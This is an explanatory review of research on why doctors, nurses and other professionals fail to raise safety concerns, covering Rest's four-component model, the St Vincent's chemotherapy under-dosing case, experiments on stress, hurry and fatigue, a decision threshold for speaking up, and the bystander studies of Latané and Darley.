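# How stress, uncertainty and social pressure affect professionals' ethical judgement and willingness to raise concerns

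## What has to happen before a professional raises a concern?

Doctors, engineers, pilots, auditors and other people in high-stakes work sometimes see a danger and say nothing, or mention it once and don't bring it up again. Psychologists, management researchers and accident investigators have studied why, and how much stress, uncertainty and pressure from colleagues and managers contribute. Their work covers both judgement, meaning what people think is right, and action, meaning what they then do, and each needs separate evidence. The same questions now arise at companies that develop artificial intelligence, where some employees are responsible for finding dangers in their employer's products.

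A case at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney shows how many stages lie between a first doubt and a result. Between 2006 and 2015, a medical oncologist there gave 129 patients, most of them with head and neck cancers, a flat 100 milligrams of the chemotherapy drug carboplatin. The usual dose is 200 to 300 milligrams, depending on the patient's age, sex and kidney function, according to The New Daily's *St Vincent's cancer under-dosing occurring for years* (2016). The newspaper also quoted an official interim report, in which staff recalled bringing up the dose with the oncologist "on many occasions from at least 2005".

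The limbic, a medical news service, reported from the later inquiries that junior doctors, junior pharmacists and oncology nurses had all asked about the low dose. Each time they accepted the oncologist's explanation, although he gave no evidence for it, and nobody treated the dosing as a clinical incident. In 2012 someone started a report in the hospital's incident system, but no one completed it. The hospital acted only in 2015, when a radiation oncologist noticed that more head and neck cancers were coming back. A tribunal eventually found the oncologist who prescribed the low dose guilty of professional misconduct. According to the limbic, he maintained that the dose spared patients side effects and that there was no evidence it had harmed them.

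To raise a concern, a nurse on that ward first had to notice that 100 milligrams was an odd dose. She had to conclude that it was wrong, and not a specialist's refinement that she was too junior to understand. Then she had to put the patient ahead of her other aims, such as getting through the shift and staying on good terms with a senior doctor, and say something. If the answer did not settle her doubt, she had to take it to somebody else. Staff at St Vincent's noticed the dose and asked about it, but did not pursue it further. The published accounts do not make clear whether the explanation persuaded them or they gave up.

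### Rest's four components

This division of the process comes from James Rest, an American psychologist who proposed in the early 1980s that moral behaviour has four components. Moral sensitivity is recognising that a situation has an ethical side. Moral judgement is working out which action is right. Moral motivation is putting that action ahead of competing aims. Moral character, which some later writers call implementation, is the persistence and skill to carry the action out. Speaking and escalating both belong to this last component.

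Each component can fail in its own way. According to Rest's list, which Bebeau (2008) sets out in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, a well-meaning person can miss the problem, build an elaborate and privately convincing justification, put personal concerns first, or falter when the time comes to act. Bebeau, who taught ethics to dental students and worked with Rest, warns against reading the components as a fixed sequence, because they interact and a person can start from any of them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Bebeau cites, argues that people often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. On that view, a nurse might look away first and decide later that the dose was probably fine. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of oncology staff, similarly notes that clinicians who described a colleague's lapse as low in harm may have reached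 that assessment after failing to speak, as an excuse for their silence.

*The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) compared the scores of 385 dental students from five year groups on tests of all four components. The correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so skill at one component was a poor guide to skill at another. The correlations may be low partly because noisy scores pull them towards zero. Raters of the sensitivity test had agreed so little that the researchers had to rescore a sample of 120 students. Still, the result is consistent with reviews across the professions, in which tests of moral judgement explain roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour.

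How people see their job may explain part of the remainder. In *Professional Identity as a Mechanism Linking Moral Sensitivity to Moral Courage*, a survey of clinical nurses, the strength of a nurse's professional identity accounted for about 26% of the statistical link between recognising ethical problems and showing courage over them. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot establish which came first. Writers on clinical ethics have given less attention to the later components, motivation and action. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of work on swallowing disorders, found plenty about recognising and reasoning through dilemmas but little about either of these.

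Small chances of failure add up when every step has to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a professional facing a real danger has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps once the previous one has succeeded: noticing the danger, judging it correctly, putting it first and speaking up. The chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80% a step it is 41%, so most dangers would go unreported even though each step fails only one time in five. If the first attempt gets nowhere and the professional has to escalate, a fifth step with the same odds lowers the two figures to 59% and 33%.

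By the same arithmetic, help can do the most good at the weakest step. If three steps each have a 95% chance of success and a fourth has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 26%. Making the three strong steps certain would raise that only to 30%, while raising the weak step to 60% would double it.

If five people each had an independent 41% chance of speaking, at least one would speak about 93% of the time. The chance is probably lower for five colleagues on a ward, because their decisions are not independent. They hear the same explanation from the same senior doctor and, as the bystander experiments found, they take their cue from one another's calm.

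### The basic terms

Speaking up, which researchers also call voice, means telling someone who could act that something looks unsafe or wrong. Silence means having a concern and choosing not to voice it, so a doctor who never noticed the wrong dose is not silent in this sense. Escalation means taking a concern to a higher or more independent level when the first attempt has failed or seems likely to fail, as when a pharmacist goes from the oncologist to the head of department. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to stop it, through internal or external channels outside the ordinary line of command. The pharmacist would be whistleblowing if they wrote to the health ministry.

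Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished for asking questions, expressing doubts or admitting mistakes. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, distinguishes the perceived safety of speaking up from its perceived efficacy. Staff who feel safe may still keep quiet because they expect nothing to change, an expectation researchers call futility.

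Four more terms describe how this kind of work can harm people. Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right action but something prevents them from taking it. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. A second victim is a professional traumatised by an error or adverse event they took part in. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of effectiveness after prolonged stress at work.

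### How common silence is

Carrillo, Serpa and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, surveyed 1,152 healthcare trainees, most of them in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, of whom 771 had clinical experience. In the previous four weeks, 88.3% of the experienced group had had a concern about patient safety, and 37.9% had at least once said nothing while watching a situation that was risky for a patient. More than half of those who stayed silent said they had done so once or twice. In the experienced group, 27.8% had withheld information that could have prevented an incident.

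The same trainees also spoke up a good deal, and 68.9% had helped to stop another professional from making a harmful error. When asked about safety rules, 63.3% said they had seen a professional ignore an important one, 59.3% had warned someone about it, and 40.5% had let it pass at least once. If everyone in the last two groups had also reported seeing a breach, then nearly two-thirds of the witnesses held back on some occasion, and most of those spoke up on another, so staff can't be sorted into those who speak up and those who don't. Trainees with more concerns reported both more speaking up and more silence, so a ward with little reported silence may be one where staff notice few problems.

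Of the trainees surveyed, 39.4% said fear of a bad reaction from professionals or teachers was a moderate or complete barrier to speaking up. Only 17.4% said the same about being unsure whether the patient was at risk. This suggests that concerns are often lost after a trainee has judged that there is a risk but before they speak, though trainees could not report dangers they had missed. Carrillo and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through teachers and relied on the trainees' memories, so the percentages are rough estimates for this group and less reliable for the countries studied.

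### How researchers study it

Hypothetical dilemmas isolate ethical judgement better than other methods do. The Defining Issues Test, which grew out of research using such dilemmas, records which moral arguments people favour when they consider a problem, and researchers can give it to thousands of people. Because the test presents the problem to them, it cannot show whether they would have noticed it themselves. It also does not record what they would do.

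In studies of stated intentions, researchers describe a scene, often a clinician about to examine a wound with unwashed hands, and ask respondents how likely they would be to speak up. Everyone answers about the same event, and researchers can change one detail at a time, such as who else is in the room, to see what makes a difference. The weakness is that people may not act as they say they would. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study of this type among healthcare staff, notes that respondents may give the answer that makes them look good. They also have time to weigh risks and benefits, which a busy clinic seldom allows, and they don't risk losing a real colleague's goodwill. People are also poor at predicting their own emotions. Earlier research found that clinicians' judgements on paper often resemble those they make with actual patients, so the problem is mainly with predictions of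 action.

The clearest evidence that people overstate their own resistance comes from experiments on obedience, in which many more people predict that they would disobey than actually do. Clinical surveys hint at the same tendency, but less strongly. Trainees without clinical experience in the Ibero-American survey rated their likelihood of speaking up about the unwashed hands at 5.8 out of 7, against 5.4 among those with experience. Carrillo and colleagues suspect that the novices overestimated themselves. The difference is small, and the groups differed in other ways, with 84% of the novices in Mexico, against 34% of the rest. Ahn and Kim (2024), in *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, surveyed 314 nurses and found a correlation of only 0.21 between how likely they said they were to speak up and how often they reported having done so. That correlation alone doesn't show whether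 the nurses overestimated or underestimated themselves. Not everyone expects to speak up. Austrian medical students, in *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital*, saw a serious risk in a similar scene but rated their likelihood of speaking up at 2.3.

In surveys of past conduct, professionals report what they did rather than predict what they would do. These surveys cover real events and can count the times someone had a concern but said nothing. An observer would usually miss these cases, because a person who says nothing may be worried or content. But memories fade, respondents still want to look good, and a survey at one point in time cannot separate causes from effects.

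Staged simulations let researchers watch what people do. Schmutz, Grande and Sax, in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting* (2022), had anaesthesia teams anaesthetise a manikin twice while a doctor who was in on the experiment broke minor hygiene rules. Because the researchers had planted the violations, they knew there was something to speak up about and could compare what people intended to do with what they did. A simulation puts no patient at risk, and probably no one's career. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, another simulation study, makes no claim about how closely participants' behaviour matched their ordinary practice.

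Field records, such as incident logs, inquiry reports and tribunal rulings, describe situations with real stakes. They over-represent disasters, because a danger that nobody mentioned and that hurt nobody goes unrecorded. The people who compile them also know the outcome, and they can disagree about what happened. At St Vincent's, the interim report described staff who repeatedly raised concerns about the dose from 2005. NSW Health's *St Vincent's Chemotherapy Final Report* (2016), a ministerial media release, said that clinical staff had failed to recognise and report the problem. The tribunal concluded that the practice had gone "undiscussed or unchallenged until mid-2015" in the team meetings where specialists discussed their patients, while a parliamentary committee did not find it credible that senior staff had been unaware. These accounts are compatible if junior staff asked the oncologist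 privately and nobody pressed the point in front of his peers, but the published findings do not establish whether that happened.

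## Does stress by itself make people act less ethically?

*Ethical Decision Making in Organizations* (Selart and Johansen, 2011) cites a 1997 American survey in which 48% of workers said they had responded to job pressure with unethical or illegal acts. That figure is hard to interpret because people may use pressure as an excuse, and stressful workplaces tend to have other faults too, such as poor managers or too few staff. Experimenters avoid both problems by putting a random half of their participants under stress and comparing how the two halves behave. Their results give much less support than the survey to the idea that stress makes people less ethical.

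Stress could make people act less ethically in more than one way. Stressed people attend to fewer things, so they may overlook an ethical problem that isn't central to their task. They may also notice the problem but be less willing to act on it. Selart and Johansen point out that these two failures need different remedies. A safety reminder may help a manager who has missed a danger, but it is of little use to one who saw the danger and chose to meet the deadline.

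### Acute stress and moral dilemmas

Acute stress is a short-lived reaction to an immediate threat. Many laboratories induce it with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants prepare a speech for a few minutes, then deliver it to a panel that shows no sign of approval. They then do mental arithmetic aloud, usually counting down from a large number in awkward steps, and must start again after each mistake. Researchers measure the stress hormone cortisol in saliva to check that the procedure has worked. A control group does similar tasks without such a panel.

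Youssef, Dookeeram and colleagues (2012), in *Stress alters personal moral decision making*, put 32 students through this test and compared their answers to thirty dilemmas with those of 33 controls. Some dilemmas had no moral content. Others were impersonal, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The personal dilemmas involved direct harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path when that is the only way to stop it. Stressed students gave fewer utilitarian answers, meaning they less often accepted harming one person for a better overall result. The difference appeared only in the personal dilemmas.

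The arithmetic in the Trier test uses up mental capacity, so it could affect answers even without stress. Li, Gao and Zhang (2022) therefore left it out of *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*. They told 26 students to prepare a speech that they would have to give after judging a set of dilemmas, while 27 others recalled their last vacation. The students who expected to speak also gave fewer utilitarian answers. Li and colleagues compared scenarios in which harming someone does more good than bad with scenarios in which it does not, so that they could separate a dislike of doing harm from a failure to weigh consequences. Stress strengthened the dislike of harm but had little effect on the weighing of consequences. The stressed students also had more unpleasant feelings about the scenarios, which explained part of the effect.

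Few studies address this question. *Moral judgment and hormones*, a 2022 review, found only six studies of cortisol and moral judgement, and their results vary with the kind of dilemma. Starcke, Polzer and colleagues (2011) gave the Trier test to 20 people and a harmless version to 20 others. In emotional dilemmas, people with a stronger stress response tended to make more immoral decisions, according to *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* (Speer, Martinovici and colleagues, 2023). In experiments on everyday decisions that Li and colleagues review, however, stressed participants made more altruistic choices.

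Even a reliable shift on the footbridge dilemma would be weak evidence about professional ethics. Many people think it is right to refuse to push a man to his death. The dilemma sets one defensible principle against another, so switching between them doesn't make someone more or less ethical. Professionals with a safety concern seldom face that kind of conflict. A junior pharmacist at St Vincent's who doubted the carboplatin dose had to risk annoying a senior doctor for a patient's sake, and the trolley problems involve no such risk to the person deciding. They also guarantee the result of each option, whereas staff on a ward have to act without being sure.

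Scoring the answers is also difficult, because a participant who refuses to push the man may be following a rule against killing or may simply prefer to do nothing, and the traditional method counts both as the same answer. To separate the two, researchers now often use a statistical model called CNI (consequences, norms and inaction), with added versions of each story in which the rule calls for action. Someone who always prefers to do nothing then gives a different pattern of answers from someone who follows rules. In one Trier-test experiment analysed this way, described by Li and colleagues, stressed participants followed norms more closely and also had a stronger preference for inaction. The preference for inaction is more relevant here because silence is a kind of inaction, but later studies of chronic stress have not confirmed it.

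### Acute stress and conduct

Economic games come closer to measuring conduct, because participants decide what to do with real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives money and chooses how much to give a stranger. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, pooled 23 studies with 2,197 participants, some of whom had first gone through a stressful procedure. For sharing and similar behaviour, they found a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −0.06, which was not statistically different from zero. The SMD is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. An SMD of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If −0.06 were the true value, the average stressed participant would be about as generous as someone at the 48th percentile of the control group.

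The individual studies have conflicting results. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm to study how people respond to threat in social interactions*, a review of the method, reports that men who had just been through a group version of the test trusted strangers more and shared more money with them. Some researchers take this as a sign that people under threat seek allies. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) found that neither cortisol nor noradrenergic activity, both part of the body's stress response, changed how people shared. Nitschke and colleagues could not explain the differences between studies by the type of stressor, the participants' sex or the delay before the game, although the complexity of the decision and whether the money went to a person or a charity mattered somewhat.

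An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects in different people. Speer and colleagues tested for this in 120 students, who searched pairs of cartoons for three differences and earned up to 40 cents each time they said they had found all three. Half of the pairs had only one or two differences, so students who claimed to have found three in those pairs were cheating. The students did one block of the task, then either a stress test or an easy control task, then a second block. The stress test alternated holding a hand in ice water with counting backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17, in front of an unfriendly experimenter and a camera. In the first block, the students cheated on 43% of the pairs where they could, and individual rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

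In the second block both groups again cheated 43% of the time on average, but stress had widened the gap between honest and dishonest students. After setting aside the most extreme students, who had little room to change in one direction, Speer and colleagues fitted this model:

log-odds of cheating = constant + 1.26B + 0.23S + 0.52(B × S)

B is how much a student had cheated in the first block, in standard deviations above or below the average, and S is 1 for stressed students and 0 for the others. Stress changes the log-odds of cheating by 0.23 + 0.52B. It roughly doubles the odds for a student one standard deviation above the average and cuts them by about a quarter for a student one standard deviation below. The effect reverses at about 0.44 standard deviations below the average, so stress made the typical student slightly less honest.

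Speer and colleagues argue that stress weakens self-control, so people fall back on what they would do without thinking. On this account, stress makes habitual cheats cheat more and makes it harder for honest people to override their honesty. If professionals respond in the same way, stress would do most harm where cutting corners is already a habit, and could even protect a well-practised routine of checking and reporting. The evidence is thin, because the stakes were a few cents and the model as written treats about 3,000 decisions by 96 students as nearly independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

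Unlike giving away money, helping a colleague or writing up an incident takes effort. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* tested whether stress makes men less willing to make an effort for someone else. The men could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handgrip and earn up to ten. On half of the trials, the credits went to the next participant, whom they knew only by his first name. The 45 men in the control group were as willing to make a light effort for him as for themselves, but the 46 stressed men were more willing to make it for themselves. The researchers found no such difference between the groups at higher levels of effort. Stressed men who chose to squeeze did so as hard as the control group, so stress affected their decision to help and not their ability.

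The design of *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* weakens this result. A reviewer objected that the researchers had chosen their sample size for a simpler comparison than the three-way interactions behind most of their findings. The researchers also reported that stress had stronger effects in more selfish men, which would fit the cheating experiment, but this link appeared only when they used each man's own stress ratings, not when they compared the stressed group with the control group.

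Raising a concern usually means responding to someone else's actions. In *Acute stress during witnessing injustice shifts third-party interventions from punishing the perpetrator* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues had about 50 people watch one player divide money with another. The observers could pay to take money from the divider, pay to compensate the recipient, or keep their own money. Some were first stressed by holding a hand in ice water. When the split was very unfair, 80:20 or worse, stressed observers compensated the recipient more often and spent less on punishing the divider. On a ward, a similar shift might lead a nurse to quietly correct a doctor's mistake without confronting the doctor.

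That shift may not be real, because Wang and colleagues found it only when they examined the most unfair cases separately. Across all the splits, from fair to very unfair, the effect was not significant. *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress on Individuals' Prosocial Behaviors*, a 2022 experiment, reports a result in the opposite direction. Its stressed participants spent an average of 8.0 tokens in a punishment task, against 5.0 in the control group, though they did not punish more often. In the pooled data of Nitschke and colleagues, the SMD for costly punishment was −0.11, again too small to distinguish from zero.

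Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled experiments in which people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and found that acute stress made no difference to their choices. This result does not support the popular explanation that people behave badly under stress because it makes them choose immediate rewards.

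### Chronic stress

Researchers can't ethically put volunteers under stress for months, so they ask people how stressed they have been and look for correlations. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018) did this with 197 Chinese students in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*. Students who reported more stress over the past month accepted fewer utilitarian actions. The correlation was −0.16, so stress accounted for less than 3% of the variation. When the researchers split the students into a more stressed and a less stressed half, the two halves did not differ in attention to norms or consequences, as measured by the CNI model, but the more stressed half had a stronger preference for inaction.

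Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed the raw data in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*. The students had rated each action on a six-point scale, which the original analysis reduced to yes or no. Zou and colleagues again found a weak link between stress and inaction when they used the yes-or-no answers, but not when they used the full ratings. They then ran a preregistered replication with 208 adults and found no link with stress using any of four scoring methods.

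In the replication, the correlation between stress and utilitarian answers was 0.07. For a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.21, which excludes the original −0.16 but not a weaker effect. Zou and colleagues suggest that people adapt to long-running stress and draw on support from others. They also excluded anyone who had recently had an acutely stressful event, so the result applies to long-running stress.

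Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in their survey of 337 American students, *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*. More stressed students paid less attention to moral norms (a correlation of −0.19) and slightly more to consequences, but stress had no significant link with inaction. On a version of the Defining Issues Test, more stressed students also favoured self-interested arguments a little more often (a correlation of 0.11). Chen and colleagues had discarded 251 of 588 completed questionnaires for signs of carelessness, and 85% of the remaining students were female.

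The effect therefore differs across the studies in direction as well as size. Even a consistent correlation would not show that stress was the cause, since people who feel powerless or depressed may report more stress and also judge dilemmas differently. The three samples provide no evidence about burnout.

### Time pressure

In the best-known experiment on hurry, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent seminary students training for the ministry to another building to give a short talk. They told some students that they were already late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. According to the Duke Chronicle (2014), 16 of the 40 students offered help. Telling the assistant about the man counted as help.

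In a summary for Stanford University, Lyons-Padilla reports that 63% of the students with time to spare stopped, compared with 10% of those who were late. Some of the students were on their way to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded stranger, but this made no significant difference. There were so few students that two or three acting differently would have changed the percentages considerably, though the gap is very large.

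The experiment doesn't show why the late students helped less. Lyons-Padilla notes that people with time to spare take in more of their surroundings, so some of the late students may not have noticed that the man needed help. Others evidently did notice, as Darley and Batson saw some students arrive looking anxious and thought they had been torn between the man and the assistant waiting for them. Batson and other colleagues tested this in 1978 by varying how much the experimenter depended on the participant. Hurry reduced helping mainly when participants believed the experimenter was counting on them.

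Hurry has much less consistent effects on honesty. Researchers often test it by having people roll a die under a cup and report the number, with more money for higher rolls. They can't tell whether a given person lied, but they can infer that some people lied if a group reports far more sixes than chance would produce. *Honesty requires time* (Shalvi and colleagues, 2013) found more dishonesty when people had to answer quickly. *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, published the same year by Foerster, Pfister and colleagues, used a modified version of the task and argued that the quick response is the honest one. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 764 people, found no significant effect of time pressure on cheating.

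Studies of moral dilemmas show a similar pattern. In an early experiment that Li and colleagues summarise, participants who had to answer within eight seconds gave fewer utilitarian answers than those who had three minutes. A much larger study, with 1,413 people, found that neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task made a difference.

### Fatigue and self-control

Sleep loss seems to affect moral reasoning, though the best-known studies are small. In 2007 William Killgore and colleagues kept 26 members of the US armed forces awake for 53 hours and found that they took longer to decide about personal dilemmas. Olav Kjellevold Olsen and colleagues gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets the Defining Issues Test both when rested and when short of sleep, and found that they relied less on principled arguments when tired. Neither study measured how people act when faced with a real wrong. Christopher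 Barnes and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 2011, when they reported links between poor or short sleep and unethical conduct among students and employees. Much of that evidence is correlational, and people who sleep badly may differ in other ways.

Barnes and colleagues explained the link by ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that effort uses up. On this view, someone who has spent the day concentrating and staying polite has less self-control left for resisting temptation or for the extra work of doing the right thing. Early experiments seemed to support this. In one cited by Selart and Johansen, people who had just exercised self-control were less willing to give food or money to those in need.

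Large replications have since cast serious doubt on the theory. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger ran the same depletion experiment in 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, and found a standardised difference of 0.04. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues tested the theory again in 36 laboratories, with 3,531 participants, and found a difference of 0.06. These results remove the main reason for expecting people to behave less ethically as a demanding afternoon goes on. However, both teams used procedures that lasted minutes and measured performance on mental tasks rather than ethical conduct, so the results do not show that a surgeon is as careful after a night on call as after a night's sleep. Sleep loss also impairs attention and mood, which could affect conduct.

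### Performance pressure

In *Forecasting and ethical decision-making*, the psychologist Cheryl Stenmark (2013) tested whether pressure to perform leads to less ethical decisions. She had 76 students play the manager of an electronics company and reply to four emails about ethical problems. Some believed that better answers would give them more chances to win $50. Trained judges rated how ethical the replies were, and the prize made no difference. In earlier experiments that Stenmark reviews, students who read about characters under time or performance pressure did not make less ethical decisions either.

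One of these scenarios resembles the situation of safety staff. Stenmark and Kreitler (2019), in *Pressure and Ethical Decision-making*, showed 148 students an email from a colleague about a new mobile device. The colleague wrote that safety tests had linked the device to headaches, though the cause was unclear, and asked whether to leave the results out of a report, since including them might delay the launch. The researchers told the high-pressure group that they would be assessed and ranked against the others. Judges rated this group's decisions no less ethical than those of the low-pressure group. The students then rated a separate business dilemma. Those under high pressure saw its consequences as closer in time and felt closer to the people affected, but they did not see the harm as greater or more likely.

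The pressure was mild, and the high-pressure group felt only about 0.4 standard deviations more of it than the other students. More importantly, both experiments rewarded good answers, and a good answer would include the safety data, so students who wanted to impress the judges had good reason to be ethical. In a company, the pressure usually comes from people who want the launch to go ahead, so the ethical choice disappoints them. The experiments show that being judged does not in itself impair ethical reasoning, but they did not test whether management pressure does.

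Selart and Johansen studied project leaders at a Swedish civil engineering company. They asked 38 of them whether acts such as skipping part of a quality check to meet a deadline were justifiable, and used the answers to measure whether the project leaders recognised an ethical problem. They asked 39 others whether they would consider doing such things. Project leaders who reported more stressful situations at work were somewhat more willing to act unethically, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation between stress and failing to recognise the problem was 0.14, which was not significant. Selart and Johansen conclude that stress affects ethical action more than recognition.

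These data are weak evidence. With groups of this size, the difference between correlations of 0.33 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance, even if stress affected both equally. The managers' "acting" was only what they said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. Some of the results also contradicted the theory. Managers who felt unrewarded were more willing to act unethically, but those who had experienced punishment at work were less willing, or perhaps more afraid to admit it. Selart and Johansen also acknowledge that an ethical problem is much easier to recognise in a written case than on a building site.

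### Which effects hold up

The finding that researchers have reproduced most often is that acute stress makes people more reluctant to judge direct harm acceptable for the sake of a greater good. The size of this effect is uncertain because the experiments typically had 40 to 65 participants, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The finding also gives no reason to expect a stressed engineer to approve an unsafe design.

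The largest body of data on conduct concerns sharing money, and it shows an average effect of stress close to zero. Stress could still exaggerate people's existing habits, since increases in sharing by some people would cancel out decreases by others. That idea needs a larger test, preferably with professionals and with more at stake than a few cents.

Hurry produced by far the biggest difference, 53 percentage points among the seminary students. That experiment was also one of the few in which participants had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. In nearly all the others, the researchers presented the problem in writing or on a screen, so they could not test whether stress makes people miss it. Because stress narrows attention, its most important effect on safety work may be that people miss problems, which these experiments hardly measure.

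Unlike most participants in stress experiments, the late students also had somebody waiting for them, so stopping to help meant letting that person down. Ice water and mental arithmetic raise cortisol but create no such obligation, which may be why they have so little effect on how people treat others.

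## How does uncertainty keep people from raising concerns?

In most of the stress experiments, researchers told participants what the problem was, but professionals usually have to work it out from signs such as an odd test result or a patient who looks slightly worse than an hour ago. They may be unsure whether there is any danger, whether it is their place to speak, or whether speaking would change anything. A junior pharmacist at St Vincent's could have had all three doubts. The low dose might have been right, querying it might have been a senior pharmacist's job, and the oncologist had already given other staff an answer.

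Uncertainty about whether a danger is real affects professionals' judgement. Even those who have decided that it is real may not raise concerns if they doubt that it is their place to speak or are unsure what would happen if they did.

### A threshold for speaking up

A simple decision rule shows how these doubts combine. Let p be the chance that the concern is right, and r the chance that speaking prevents the harm. H is the weight the person gives to that harm. C is the cost of speaking in any case, such as an awkward conversation, and F is the extra cost of a false alarm, such as embarrassment or a delayed treatment. Speaking is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its expected cost:

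p·r·H > C + (1 − p)·F

Moving every term with p to the left gives p(r·H + F) > C + F, so the break-even value of p is:

p* = (C + F) / (r·H + F)

With the invented values H = 100, r = 0.5, C = 5 and F = 10, the threshold is 15/60, or 0.25, so a nurse who thinks there is a 30% chance that a dose is wrong should speak. If r falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 15/30, or 0.5, and the same nurse stays silent although her view of the dose hasn't changed. If instead r stays at 0.5 and C rises to 15, the threshold is 25/60, or about 0.42. Once C is greater than r·H, the threshold is above 1, and by this rule even someone certain of the danger has no reason to speak.

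Doubt about whether it is one's place to speak affects both C and r in the rule. Speaking out of turn is more awkward, which raises C. If a colleague will probably raise the matter anyway, speaking makes less difference, which lowers r.

The person who speaks bears most of C and F, while the patient bears the harm. The hospital may lose only a few minutes of a consultant's time to a mistaken query. If C = 1 and F = 2 for the hospital, its threshold is 3/52, or about 6%. So if a nurse puts the chance of an error at between 6% and 25%, the hospital would want to hear her concern, but she has personal reasons to keep it to herself.

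People seldom know p or r, and nobody does this calculation in the middle of a shift. The rule also treats speaking up as a yes-or-no choice, though asking a question is less risky than making an accusation and may be enough. It leaves out the option of waiting for more information, as well as the effect on later occasions, when colleagues may remember that a question was welcome or that this nurse tends to panic. It also assumes that a patient's injury and a nurse's embarrassment can be measured on the same scale. If her professional code requires her to report a suspected overdose whatever the consequences for her, the rule may help to predict what she does, but it doesn't settle what she ought to do.

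Clinicians seem to weigh the downsides of speaking up in roughly this way. Many of the 32 Swiss doctors and nurses in *Trade-offs between voice and silence* described asking themselves whether the risk to the patient justified the downsides, although the interviewers had avoided the language of trade-offs. When they talked about preventing harm, they always meant harm to a particular patient, and none gave the safety of unknown future patients as a reason to speak. H may therefore be small for a hazard that has no identifiable victim yet.

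### How other people's calm hides a danger

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed how much people's doubt about a danger depends on who else is in the room. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which male students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted in through a wall vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke within six minutes. Ten others each sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it. The rest coughed, waved the smoke away and went on writing.

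Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of them. If each person had been as likely to report it as the students who were alone, the chance of at least one report in each group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

The students who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Psychologists call the underlying process pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their doubts, sees the others looking calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong, which lowers p in the rule.

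Other people's calm is often good evidence that nothing is wrong, but it is a mistake to treat two calm people as two independent opinions when both may be waiting for someone else to react. At St Vincent's, anyone who saw junior staff carry on with the treatment could have taken that as a sign that the dose was fine.

### Leaving it to someone else

In a second experiment, participants could not see one another, so they could not take reassurance from others' calm faces. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss their problems over an intercom. One voice, which was a recording, began to choke and plead for help as if the speaker were having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure before the voice stopped, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person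 could hear it and 31% of those who thought four others could.

Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility. When several people could act, each feels less obliged to do so and expects a smaller share of the blame. The students who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided when the experiment ended, torn between guilt about not helping and fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting.

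Diffusion of responsibility was less harmful to the victim than it looks. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. But help would come later. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all. In the smoke-filled room experiment, by contrast, most groups never raised the alarm. The samples were small and the emergencies differed, but the comparison suggests that a team is at more risk when its members take reassurance from one another than when each assumes that someone else will call for help.

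Students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that it had made no difference to them. People may therefore misjudge why they stayed silent. Few of the Ibero-American trainees named uncertainty about the risk as a barrier, but it may have affected more of them than their answers suggest.

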